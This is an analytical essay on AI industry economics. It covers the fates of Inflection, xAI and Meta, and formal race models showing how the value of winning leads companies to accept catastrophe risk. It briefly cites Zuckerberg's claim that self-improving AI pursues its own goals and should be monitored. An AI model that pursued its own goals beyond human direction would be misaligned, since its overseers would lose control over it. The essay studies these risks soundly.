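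Signing noncancellable contracts with suppliers also affects how much danger Anthropic might accept. It then needs revenue from new models to pay its bills, so delaying a model for safety costs it more than before. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder votes, which protects them from shareholders who want faster growth, but the company must still pay its suppliers.

Some of those suppliers would have good reason to be lenient. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and customers who bought through their cloud platforms provided 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 24 Chasa. If Amazon and Google forced Anthropic into bankruptcy, they would lose a customer and much of their investment. But they might not be able to help much in a general slump. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple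 whammy" if AI makes less money than expected, with share prices falling, debts becoming harder to repay and promised revenue never arriving.

If Anthropic alone were in trouble, Amazon or Google would probably offer it easier terms in exchange for more shares or more control. Anthropic might then keep its staff, customers and models but lose its independence.

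## Inflection, xAI and Meta: what happened to companies that fell behind

The California start-up Inflection lost its independence in March 2024, when Microsoft, one of its investors, hired most of its staff and paid for the right to use its models. xAI and Meta later fell behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic too, but their owners could afford other remedies. Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, spent more on AI.

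### Inflection's deal with Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. They designed its chatbot, Pi, as a sympathetic companion. By mid-2023 Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, and its investors valued it at $4 billion.

Inflection's technology was not far behind. Twelve days before the deal, it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. But Pi had only about six million users a month, while ChatGPT had about 100 million a week, and Inflection had not found a good way to make money from Pi's users. It would have had to ask investors to pay for a more expensive model with little evidence that anyone would buy it.

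According to news reports at the time, Microsoft paid about $650 million. Some $620 million of this was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and the rest was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft did not buy the company itself, so the people involved came out of the deal in different ways:

- **Investors** reportedly got back 1.5 times their money if they had joined the first round, and 1.1 times if they had joined the second. They also kept their shares in what was left.
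- **Staff** mostly moved to Microsoft, where Suleyman took charge of consumer AI. The companies did not publish what employees received for their Inflection shares.
- **The remaining company** got a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling chatbots to businesses. White later said that it was no longer trying to compete with the likes of OpenAI on the next generation of models.

The investors' reported returns are hard to reconcile with the payment. The two rounds raised $225 million and $1.3 billion, so returns of 1.5 and 1.1 times would come to almost $1.8 billion. Part of the second round consisted of cloud computing credits, and Inflection probably had cash left, so the multiples may apply only to some investors. A 10% gain in nine months would be poor for a start-up investment but far better than liquidation.

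Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger. It allowed the merger because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Amazon and Google made similar deals that summer with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Inflection took risks with safety to stay independent. It had little reason to, because its founders could continue their work at Microsoft and its investors could get their money back.

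### xAI's merger into SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it with X, formerly Twitter, in 2025. SpaceX bought the combined company on February 2, 2026, in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk later said xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI, according to The Insider's *SpaceX в проспекте IPO показала убыток в $2,47 млрд от ИИ*. Most of xAI's other co-founders had left by the spring.

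The best source on xAI's finances is SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that SpaceX filed in May. SpaceX reports the results of xAI and X together as an AI division:

| Period | Revenue | Part from advertising | Operating loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
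| 2025 | $3.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | Not given | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |

Almost all of the 2023 loss came from a $3.8 billion write-down. The later losses came from building data centres, hiring staff and training models. In 2025 the division earned about $1.4 billion from everything except advertising, roughly a ninth of its capital spending. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about a third less than Twitter alone had once earned in a quarter, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out.

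xAI could still raise money, and investors gave it $20 billion in January 2026. But it was spending very fast. In the first quarter of 2026 the AI division lost about $0.6 billion before depreciation and share-based pay, on top of its $7.7 billion in capital spending. At that pace $20 billion would have lasted about seven months. xAI was not bankrupt when SpaceX bought it, but it would have had to keep persuading new investors that it could catch up.

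SpaceX gives a different reason for the merger. It plans to put AI data centres on satellites, and it wanted xAI's engineers and its own rockets in one company. This may be sincere, but the merger also gave xAI funding from Starlink, SpaceX's profitable satellite internet business, much as Karpathy had wanted Tesla to fund OpenAI. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI. Starlink and related services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, less than the AI division's loss.

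Lenders had seen xAI as a risky borrower and charged it 12.5% a year on $3 billion of notes in June 2025. SpaceX repaid the notes in March 2026 out of a new loan at about 4.6%, which cut the yearly interest on that sum from $375 million to less than $140 million. The noteholders also benefited, because they were repaid early and received a $518 million penalty payment. SpaceX took on some of the risk, as xAI brought so much debt that SpaceX was in technical default on one of its own credit lines for a month, until its banks waived the breach.

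The merger was therefore good for xAI's lenders and probably for its shareholders, who swapped their shares for shares in a company with a profitable business. It is harder to tell whether SpaceX's other shareholders paid too much, because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

### Renting computers to competitors

In May 2026, three months after the merger, SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. They later expanded the deal, and payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*.

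The AI division's revenue nearly tripled from the previous quarter to $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Most of that revenue was rent. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, describes the business as closer to a cloud provider than an AI laboratory, and reports that competitors have so far overshadowed SpaceX's own Grok models.

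One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter. That was about $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. The division spent $16.4 billion on capital projects in the same three months, more than twice its revenue. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice once certain fixed periods end in early 2027, so SpaceX could be left with many expensive, unused data centres.

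After xAI's models fell behind, its data centres became its most valuable asset, because the leaders were short of computing power. In a strictly winner-take-all market, those data centres would have been worth very little. A company that has fallen behind can still make money by supplying computing power to the leaders, at least while demand lasts.

Musk may still hope to catch up. Under the original agreement he could also cancel on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX told investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects. SpaceX was training a new model, Grok 5, when it filed the prospectus. It had also secured an option to buy Cursor, a maker of programming tools, for $60 billion in shares, partly to get data on how programmers work.

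SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Google, reportedly for about $920 million a month. Google could afford its own chips, so it presumably pays that much because it needs the capacity. If so, Musk is now helping the company he feared when he co-founded OpenAI.

xAI has often been less careful than its competitors about danger to the public. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a published safety report. According to The Insider, SpaceX is also defending several lawsuits over Grok's tools for making and editing images. Musk had promoted Grok from the start as a chatbot with fewer restrictions, so he might have released the same products even if xAI had not been behind and in a hurry.

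### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's Llama models had made it the best-known supplier of open-weight AI in the two years before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version of Llama 4 reached second place on a leaderboard based on users' votes, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it. The public version later came 32nd on the same leaderboard. Meta also postponed the largest version, called Behemoth. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

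Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work that June. Through a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI, he hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an internal memo, Zuckerberg wrote that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. The memo named 11 top researchers he had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

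Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and probably very few offers, if any, were that large. But OpenAI took the threat seriously enough to review its own pay. Several of Meta's recruits left within about a month of joining, despite the pay.

Meta's capital spending, most of it for data centres and the equipment in them, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025. In January 2026 Meta forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, roughly as much as in the previous two years together.

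The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Independent tests put it a little behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta's spending had greatly narrowed the gap. Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, but in August it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. By then Chinese companies had taken most of the open-weight market.

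Falling behind in AI did not damage Meta's main business, just as it had not damaged Google's. Meta's revenue, nearly all from advertising, grew by about 22% in 2025, the year of its worst embarrassment in AI.

### When it pays to overspend by $200 billion

Zuckerberg acknowledged on a podcast in September 2025 that AI might be a bubble and that Meta might end up "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars". But he thought the greater risk was to plan for superintelligence in five years and see it arrive in three, which would leave Meta "out of position" on the most important technology in history (Lazarus, 2025, *It’s not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*).

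This can be written as a decision rule. Let *C* be the money Meta wastes if it builds too much, and let *V* be the prize gap between being ready in time and being late. If the extra spending raises the chance of being ready by *Δp*, it is worth *Δp × V* on average. So it pays when

*Δp > C/V*.

With *C* at $200 billion, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Prize gap *V* | How much overspending must raise the chance of winning it |
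|---|---|
| $200 billion | 100 percentage points |
| $500 billion | 40 points |
| $1 trillion | 20 points |
| $2 trillion | 10 points |
| $10 trillion | 2 points |
| $50 trillion | 0.4 points |

Meta's market value was about $2 trillion when Zuckerberg spoke. If being ready for superintelligence would double that, then to justify spending $200 billion he needed to believe it would raise Meta's chances of being ready by ten percentage points. That is a substantial claim, and people could dispute it by looking at what the last $200 billion had achieved. If the prize is $10 trillion, he needs only two points, and nobody can measure a difference that small. At $50 trillion, almost any spending plan passes this test. The result depends mostly on the assumed size of the prize, which is the number with the least evidence behind it.

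The simple rule slightly overstates how much the prize must be worth to justify Zuckerberg's spending, because he wastes the money only if superintelligence comes late. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it comes early, and that if it does, the extra data centres raise Meta's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. The overall gain is then 10 points (0.25 × 40), and the expected waste is $150 billion (0.75 × $200 billion), so the prize has to be worth $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion.

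Meta could also recover some of the wasted money by renting out spare computers, as SpaceX did. If it got back half of the $200 billion, all the thresholds in the table would halve. But if the whole industry had built too much, other companies would be renting out their spare computers too, and rents would be low.

The bet also looks worse because Meta's competitors can respond. If four companies each spend an extra $200 billion to get ahead, the combined $800 billion may leave everyone's chances unchanged. The rule also includes only Meta's own costs. If the rush added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that cost the world $100 trillion, about a year's output, the expected cost would be $100 billion, mostly to people outside Meta. If Meta had to include that, *C* would be $300 billion, and with a $2 trillion prize the threshold would rise from 10 points to 15.

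### How large Zuckerberg thinks the prize is

In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay from August 2026, Zuckerberg called AI probably the most competitive industry in history and wrote that companies copy each other's innovations "within months". He still thought that a lead of even two months was "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model.

A two-month lead can be valuable but still worth less than $200 billion. Suppose the leader earns an extra $300 billion a year for as long as it stays ahead, which is several times Anthropic's annualized revenue in late 2026. Two months of that is worth $50 billion, so Meta could not justify spending $200 billion on it even if the spending guaranteed the lead. To earn an extra $2 trillion, Meta would have to stay ahead for almost seven years, and Zuckerberg himself expects others to copy it within months.

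The prize becomes large enough only if a short lead can become permanent, and Zuckerberg's essay also contains an argument that it can. He wrote that any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards improving itself "will inherently fall behind". A self-improving AI might in theory learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A laboratory with just over 1% of the world's computing power would then have more effective computing power than everyone else combined.

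That calculation assumes that nobody else gets the improvement. If competitors copied it within months, as Zuckerberg says they copy everything else, the leader would have to do something decisive before they caught up. He doesn't explain how the two ideas fit together. Both could be true if copying works now but becomes too slow once AI improves itself. In that case, we can't tell much from today's two-month leads about how valuable the final lead would be.

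The essay is also the clearest sign of how much danger Zuckerberg might accept to keep up. He wrote that self-improving AI by definition pursues its own goals, but need not be harmful as long as people direct most of the world's AI. He wanted laboratories to watch such systems carefully and coordinate if they saw harmful behaviour. He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors. So he treats self-improving AI as something Meta must build because others will, which resembles a government's reasoning in an arms race.

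But Zuckerberg also seems to think the danger is small. He is surprised that AI developers talk so much about doom, and he expects many competing AI systems to keep each other in check. Someone who believes this would take the same risks even without a fear of losing. It is therefore unclear whether competition makes him accept danger or he just sees less of it than other people do.

### Who could stop such a bet

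Shareholders could normally replace a chief executive who wanted to risk $200 billion on a forecast. At Meta they can't, because Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes despite owning a much smaller share of the company. Musk kept 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. His shares also let him choose a majority of the board, so other shareholders effectively can't outvote or remove him (The Decoder, *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*).

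Investors who disagree can still sell their shares. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. The fall made him save money elsewhere, and he cut more than 20,000 jobs, but he kept funding virtual reality, the part of the company that investors disliked most. That division lost about $14 billion in 2022 and about $19 billion in 2025.

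Lenders may have more influence than shareholders. The terms of SpaceX's $20 billion loan limit its debt, minus most of its cash, to 3.75 times a measure of its yearly earnings, or 4.25 times for a year after a large acquisition. They also forbid it to sell Starlink to outsiders. If Musk kept borrowing for AI faster than earnings grew, he would eventually need the lenders' permission. But the debt limit protects the lenders' money, and would not stop SpaceX from doing something dangerous that cost little.

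Zuckerberg has given up a little control over safety. In the August essay, he said that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check that each release met them. He argued that no one should make these decisions alone. This is an improvement if the directors are willing to say no. But Zuckerberg controls the vote that elects them, and the arrangement as he described it doesn't cover how much Meta spends or how much computing power it gives to a self-improving AI inside the company.

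### What advertising income changes

Zuckerberg said on the same podcast that Meta was "not at risk of going out of business," as quoted in Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg prefers "misspending a couple of hundred billion"*. By contrast, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic depended on their ability to keep raising money, which was partly beyond their control.

Meta was collecting more than $40 billion in advertising revenue every quarter when it set up its superintelligence unit. A loss of $200 billion would equal about 15 months of that revenue, or more than two years of operating profit at the 2025 level. It would hurt shareholders badly, but if the loss were spread over several years, Meta could still pay its staff and bills.

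A start-up can run out of money before it finds out whether its bet was right. Suppose it needs new funding every year, and investors have a one-in-five chance of refusing each time. It then has about a 51% chance of still having money after three years and a 33% chance after five. If overspending would raise its chance of winning by 20 points provided that it lasts five years, the real increase is less than 7 points. To justify $200 billion of overspending, the prize would have to be worth more than $3 trillion. Without the funding risk, Meta would need a prize of only $1 trillion to justify the same spending.

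Meta can therefore make a bet that would be reckless for a start-up with the same opinions about AI. This counts against the idea that fear of going out of business drives companies to take extreme risks. Zuckerberg was willing to lose $200 billion when he was sure that Meta would survive either way, so a huge gamble on AI does not by itself show that a company is fighting to survive.

### Which kind of corporate death each company suffered

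| Company | Liquidation | Absorption | Loss of the lead | Failure of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | No | Yes in practice, although the legal company survived | It never led | Mostly. It stopped competing at the frontier, though Suleyman went on building AI assistants at Microsoft |
| xAI | No | Yes, by another company that Musk controlled | It was briefly among the leaders, then fell behind | Partly. It still trains Grok but earns more from helping its rivals |
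| Meta | No | No | Yes, in open-weight models | Not yet. It still says it will bring superintelligence to everyone |

None of the three went into liquidation. Inflection is the best example of a company that fell behind and lost its independence as a result, though its investors reportedly made a small profit. xAI lost its independence only technically, since the same man was in charge before and after. Meta lost a lot of money and some prestige.

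Inflection, xAI and Meta are among the luckier cases, because Inflection attracted a buyer with plenty of money and the other two had founders who controlled profitable businesses. All three also fell behind while investors and customers were spending more on AI every year. OpenAI and Anthropic are so much larger than Inflection was that few companies could absorb them, and competition authorities would be less likely to allow it. If either ran out of money in a slump, its investors might do much worse than Inflection's did.

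## Race models: how the size of the prize changes the risk a company accepts

Zuckerberg was weighing the possible loss of $200 billion of Meta's money. A company that rushes out a dangerous AI system may also raise the chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for it or its competitors to win. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races, and a simple example with two companies shows how most of them work.

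Suppose a company is worth *W* if it leads, *L* if it lags, and nothing after a catastrophe. At normal speed it has a 50% chance of leading and there is no risk of catastrophe. If it hurries, its chance of leading rises to 70%, but there is a chance *q* of catastrophe. The competitor doesn't react. A company that cares only about its expected value will hurry if

*(1 − q)(0.7W + 0.3L) > 0.5W + 0.5L*,

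which is the same as

*q < 0.2(W − L) / (0.7W + 0.3L)*.

The term *W − L* is the prize gap.

| Value of second place, as a share of first | Largest risk of catastrophe the company accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

A company in a strictly winner-take-all market would therefore accept nearly seven times as much risk as one that would keep 80% of its value in second place. The limit depends only on the ratio of *L* to *W*. If both double, it stays the same, because a catastrophe then destroys twice as much. Under Zuckerberg's rule, by contrast, a large enough prize could justify almost any fixed amount of spending.

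A company with a profitable parent should accept less risk of a catastrophe. If a company has an advertising business worth $400 billion and leading in AI would add $100 billion, second place is worth 80% of first, and the highest risk it would accept is 4%. For a start-up with no other business, the limit is 29%. So Meta has more to lose than a start-up from a disaster that would also destroy its advertising business.

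These limits depend on how much speed helps. If hurrying raised the chance of leading by only 5 points, the start-up's limit would fall from 29% to 9%. The example also assumes no danger at normal speed. If there were already a 10% risk of catastrophe, the start-up would accept about 26 more points of risk. None of these calculations include harm to anyone outside the company.

### How a close competitor reduces safety

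*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, sets out the model's mathematics and extends it. In the model, each company has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster.

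Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use the term "enmity" (*e*) for how bad it is to lose. It ranges from 0, where a competitor's victory is as good as winning, to 1, where a competitor's victory is as bad as a disaster. In the two-company example, *e* would be *1 − L/W*.

Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s − Δ*. Winning that way is worth just under *s − Δ* to the follower, while losing is worth *(1 − e)s*. The leader can prevent the follower from overtaking as long as *s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s*, or

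*s ≤ Δ/e*.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety if second place is worth 80% of first. If second place is worth half of first, the leader cuts its safety from 1 to 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If second place is worth nothing, the risk is 80%. The leader takes these risks because a rival is close behind, so a company can behave recklessly even while it is ahead. Pressure from a close rival is one possible explanation for the complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI in 2024.

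The next table applies the model's formula for the average risk, with capabilities spread evenly at random between 0 and 1.

| Value of second place, as a share of first | Risk with two companies | Risk with five companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 42% | 67% |
| 80% | 19% | 39% |

Adding companies increases the risk because, with more of them, the leader usually has a smaller lead over the runner-up. Knowing more about competitors can also increase the risk. Companies are safest in this model when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

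### Why a shared catastrophe restrains each company less

In some models, a company that neglects safety bears the losses itself. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback from unsafe work affects only the developer that did it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team caught ignoring safety loses its whole share of the benefit. A careful company is protected from these losses in both models and may even gain when a careless competitor fails.

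A shared catastrophe gives it no such protection. Return to the two companies, with second place worth nothing, and suppose that each company's haste carries the same separate risk. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of leading. This table shows the largest risk from its own haste that a company would accept:

| | Accident ruins only the company that caused it | Accident ruins both companies |
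|---|---|---|
| Competitor holds back | 29% | 29% |
| Competitor hurries | 24% | 40% |

The shared danger restrains a company less once its competitor is hurrying, because the competitor may destroy it even if it is careful. If each company's haste carries a 20% risk, both will hurry. The total risk is then 36%, and each company is worth 32% of *W* on average instead of 50%. A rule that bound both companies would allow no extra risk, since hurrying together doesn't improve either company's chance of leading.

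Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, takes this reasoning to its extreme. Tan's two players are "sovereign agents", which makes them more like the United States and China than like two companies, but the algebra is the same for both. Deploying advanced AI costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of that value. Otherwise both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

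- Leader: *(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*
- Follower: *SπV − (1 − π)D*

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Each player wants to deploy first whenever *V* is greater than *I/((1 − 2S)π)*, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has a 70% chance of being safe, a disaster costs each player 100, and the follower gets nothing. Each player then wants to go first if the AI is worth more than about 14. But the leader can expect to gain from deploying only if the AI is worth more than 57. Between 14 and 57, both players race to do something that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody did it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster costs 200 instead of 100, the range extends from 14 to 100, so a worse disaster makes the region larger. (Tan's formal statement of this result has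 a sign error, but the conclusion holds.)

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. With the same numbers, a first strike becomes attractive only when its prize exceeds 57, and a more destructive war raises that threshold.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other will immediately deploy something just as dangerous. In Tan's model, AI becomes safer with more research time. If the competitor would wait another year, holding back would reduce the risk, and the disaster terms would no longer cancel. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can keep cooperating if the loss from a disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, when a competitor's acceleration is not yet certain.

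Tan also explains why fear of a catastrophe can make a player race harder. If a player counts a disaster as a loss of 100, and thinks its own AI has a 70% chance of being safe and its competitor's only 60%, going first reduces its expected loss by 10. That alone would justify deploying, and the incentive grows with the size of the disaster. OpenAI's founders reasoned in a similar way about Google, although they feared a dictatorship more than an accident.

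### When competitors can slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result by modeling two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. The companies care only about profit. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge.

Suppose racing raises a company's profit by 20% a year, its competitor's racing lowers that profit by 10% a year, and safety improves at half the companies' top speed. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The result depends on how large that risk is:

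- **Below 5% a year, both companies race.** If they slowed down together to the pace of safety, each would lose half of its 10% net growth, which is more than the risk they would avoid.
- **Between 5% and 10%, they may race or slow down.** Each is willing to go slowly if the other does, but would race a competitor that always races.
- **Above 10%, they can't both keep racing forever.** A company would gain by slowing down for a while even on its own, because that costs it only half of its own 20% growth.

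In general, the two cutoffs are *(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed, *α* is how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how much its competitor's progress lowers that profit.

Between the cutoffs, companies do what they expect each other to do, much like the buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model of network effects. An executive who is sure a competitor will never slow down has good reason to race, and racing may confirm the competitor's belief that the executive's company won't slow down either.

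Fiercer rivalry can make it easier for companies to agree to slow down. If a competitor's racing lowered profit by 19% a year instead of 10%, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 0.5%, because the companies would gain almost nothing from racing together. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may prefer to keep racing because safety would take too long to catch up.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose each company sees its competitor's models only when they are released, six months after they are built. If companies that cooperate on safety advance at half of top speed, one that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its competitor notices. In the middle range of risk, cooperation lasts only if cheating is detected quickly enough. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could detect it sooner. In Armstrong, Bostrom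 and Shulman's model, however, more information increases the risk because companies choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to cheating.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, study deals in which the leader shares some of its technology and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind. They find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The follower must also remain able to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

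### Gan's calculation: 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up a race between three companies. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for making its AI more capable, uses 5% for safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three.

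Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
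| A common rule may delay them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule has no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the one that would maximise the companies' combined value. It doesn't count the public's losses from a catastrophe or what customers lose by waiting for better AI.

Delay is useful in this model because it gives safety research more time. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it reduces their cumulative hazard, the risk added up over time, by at least 0.25%. This is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3%:

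*Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5%*.

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the discount rate. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each company counts only a third of the danger its research creates. The other 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize, which depends on how much a head start helps (*κ*) and how much of the industry's value goes to the winner as a prize (*π*, which has a different meaning from Tan's *π*).

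The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which change is calculated first. If speed first stops affecting who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If each company instead first starts to count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

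If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the improvement, with an average of 44%.

Gan chose the value of a head start that makes racing companies devote 50% of their computing power to capability, and did not measure how much a head start helps a real company. The model was therefore bound to give the contest a large role. With that value, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a competitor by 2.5. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race.

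The calculation has no solution if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Spending 50% on capability is then not a stable choice for all three companies, however much or little speed helps them win. With a nine-month period, for example, a company whose competitors chose 50% would do better by almost stopping or by racing as fast as it could. There is also no solution if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the companies would then spend more than 50% on capability even if speed didn't help them win.

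Companies in Gan's model accept much more risk when the prize for winning is larger. In the main case, each loser is worth a quarter as much as the winner. If losers were worth half as much, and a head start helped just as much as before, racing companies would spend only 8.4% of their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If losers were worth a tenth as much, the companies would spend the maximum of 95% on capability, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

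One company can't achieve much alone. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two competitors reduce their spending on capability from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of the one the common rule would achieve if it bound all three. But companies in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it, so they can't promise to slow down if the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, so restraint is more promising there.

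### Gan's view of the White House Accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but didn't promise to limit their speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But companies would also raise their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, because moving faster would now be less dangerous. If they kept the same safety spending but followed a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

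Gan finds that if audits instead made existing safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the benefit.

Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work. They might also help if competitors could learn from them what each company had built but not released, since Fudenberg and Koh find that this knowledge makes cooperation easier. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

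### Sharing the prize

If the gap between first and second prize makes companies accept danger, they could agree to narrow the gap. In the two-company example, suppose second place would otherwise be worth nothing and the winner promises the loser 30% of the prize. The largest risk that either company accepts then falls from 29% to 14%. With the numbers used for Tan's model, the follower would need to receive 43% of the prize for the players to wait as long as is best for both.

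Tan also considers a penalty that only the first company to deploy would pay, if its AI turned out to be unsafe. The penalty would have to be twice the loss each player suffers in a disaster, and Tan admits that no company or state could put up that much money in advance. A smaller deposit would still have some effect.

Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Under this clause, companies promise to donate much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies, with second place worth half as much as first, both would benefit from promising to donate everything if they valued donated money at least 60% as much as money they kept. Companies become more willing to make the promise as the race becomes more dangerous.

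A promise to donate half of the prize makes a company more careful only if the company cares about the good causes. If it cares only about its own profit, the promise halves both the value of winning and the value of avoiding a disaster. In the model's equations, these effects cancel out and the company is no more careful than before. Giving the money to the losing company instead would make even selfish companies more careful.

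Bova and colleagues' version of the clause takes effect only if every company joins, so no company gives up profit alone. They find that companies would rarely want to abandon it later, but a winner might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. OpenAI's removal of its own profit cap is also a discouraging precedent.

### The prize and the danger that executives believe in

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing because the first player to reach advanced AI will dominate every field. So far, companies that trail the leader have kept customers and raised money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that supporters of racing overestimate the private benefits and underestimate the risks. If so, the models may describe quite well how people who expect a single winner would behave, even though those people are wrong about the prize.

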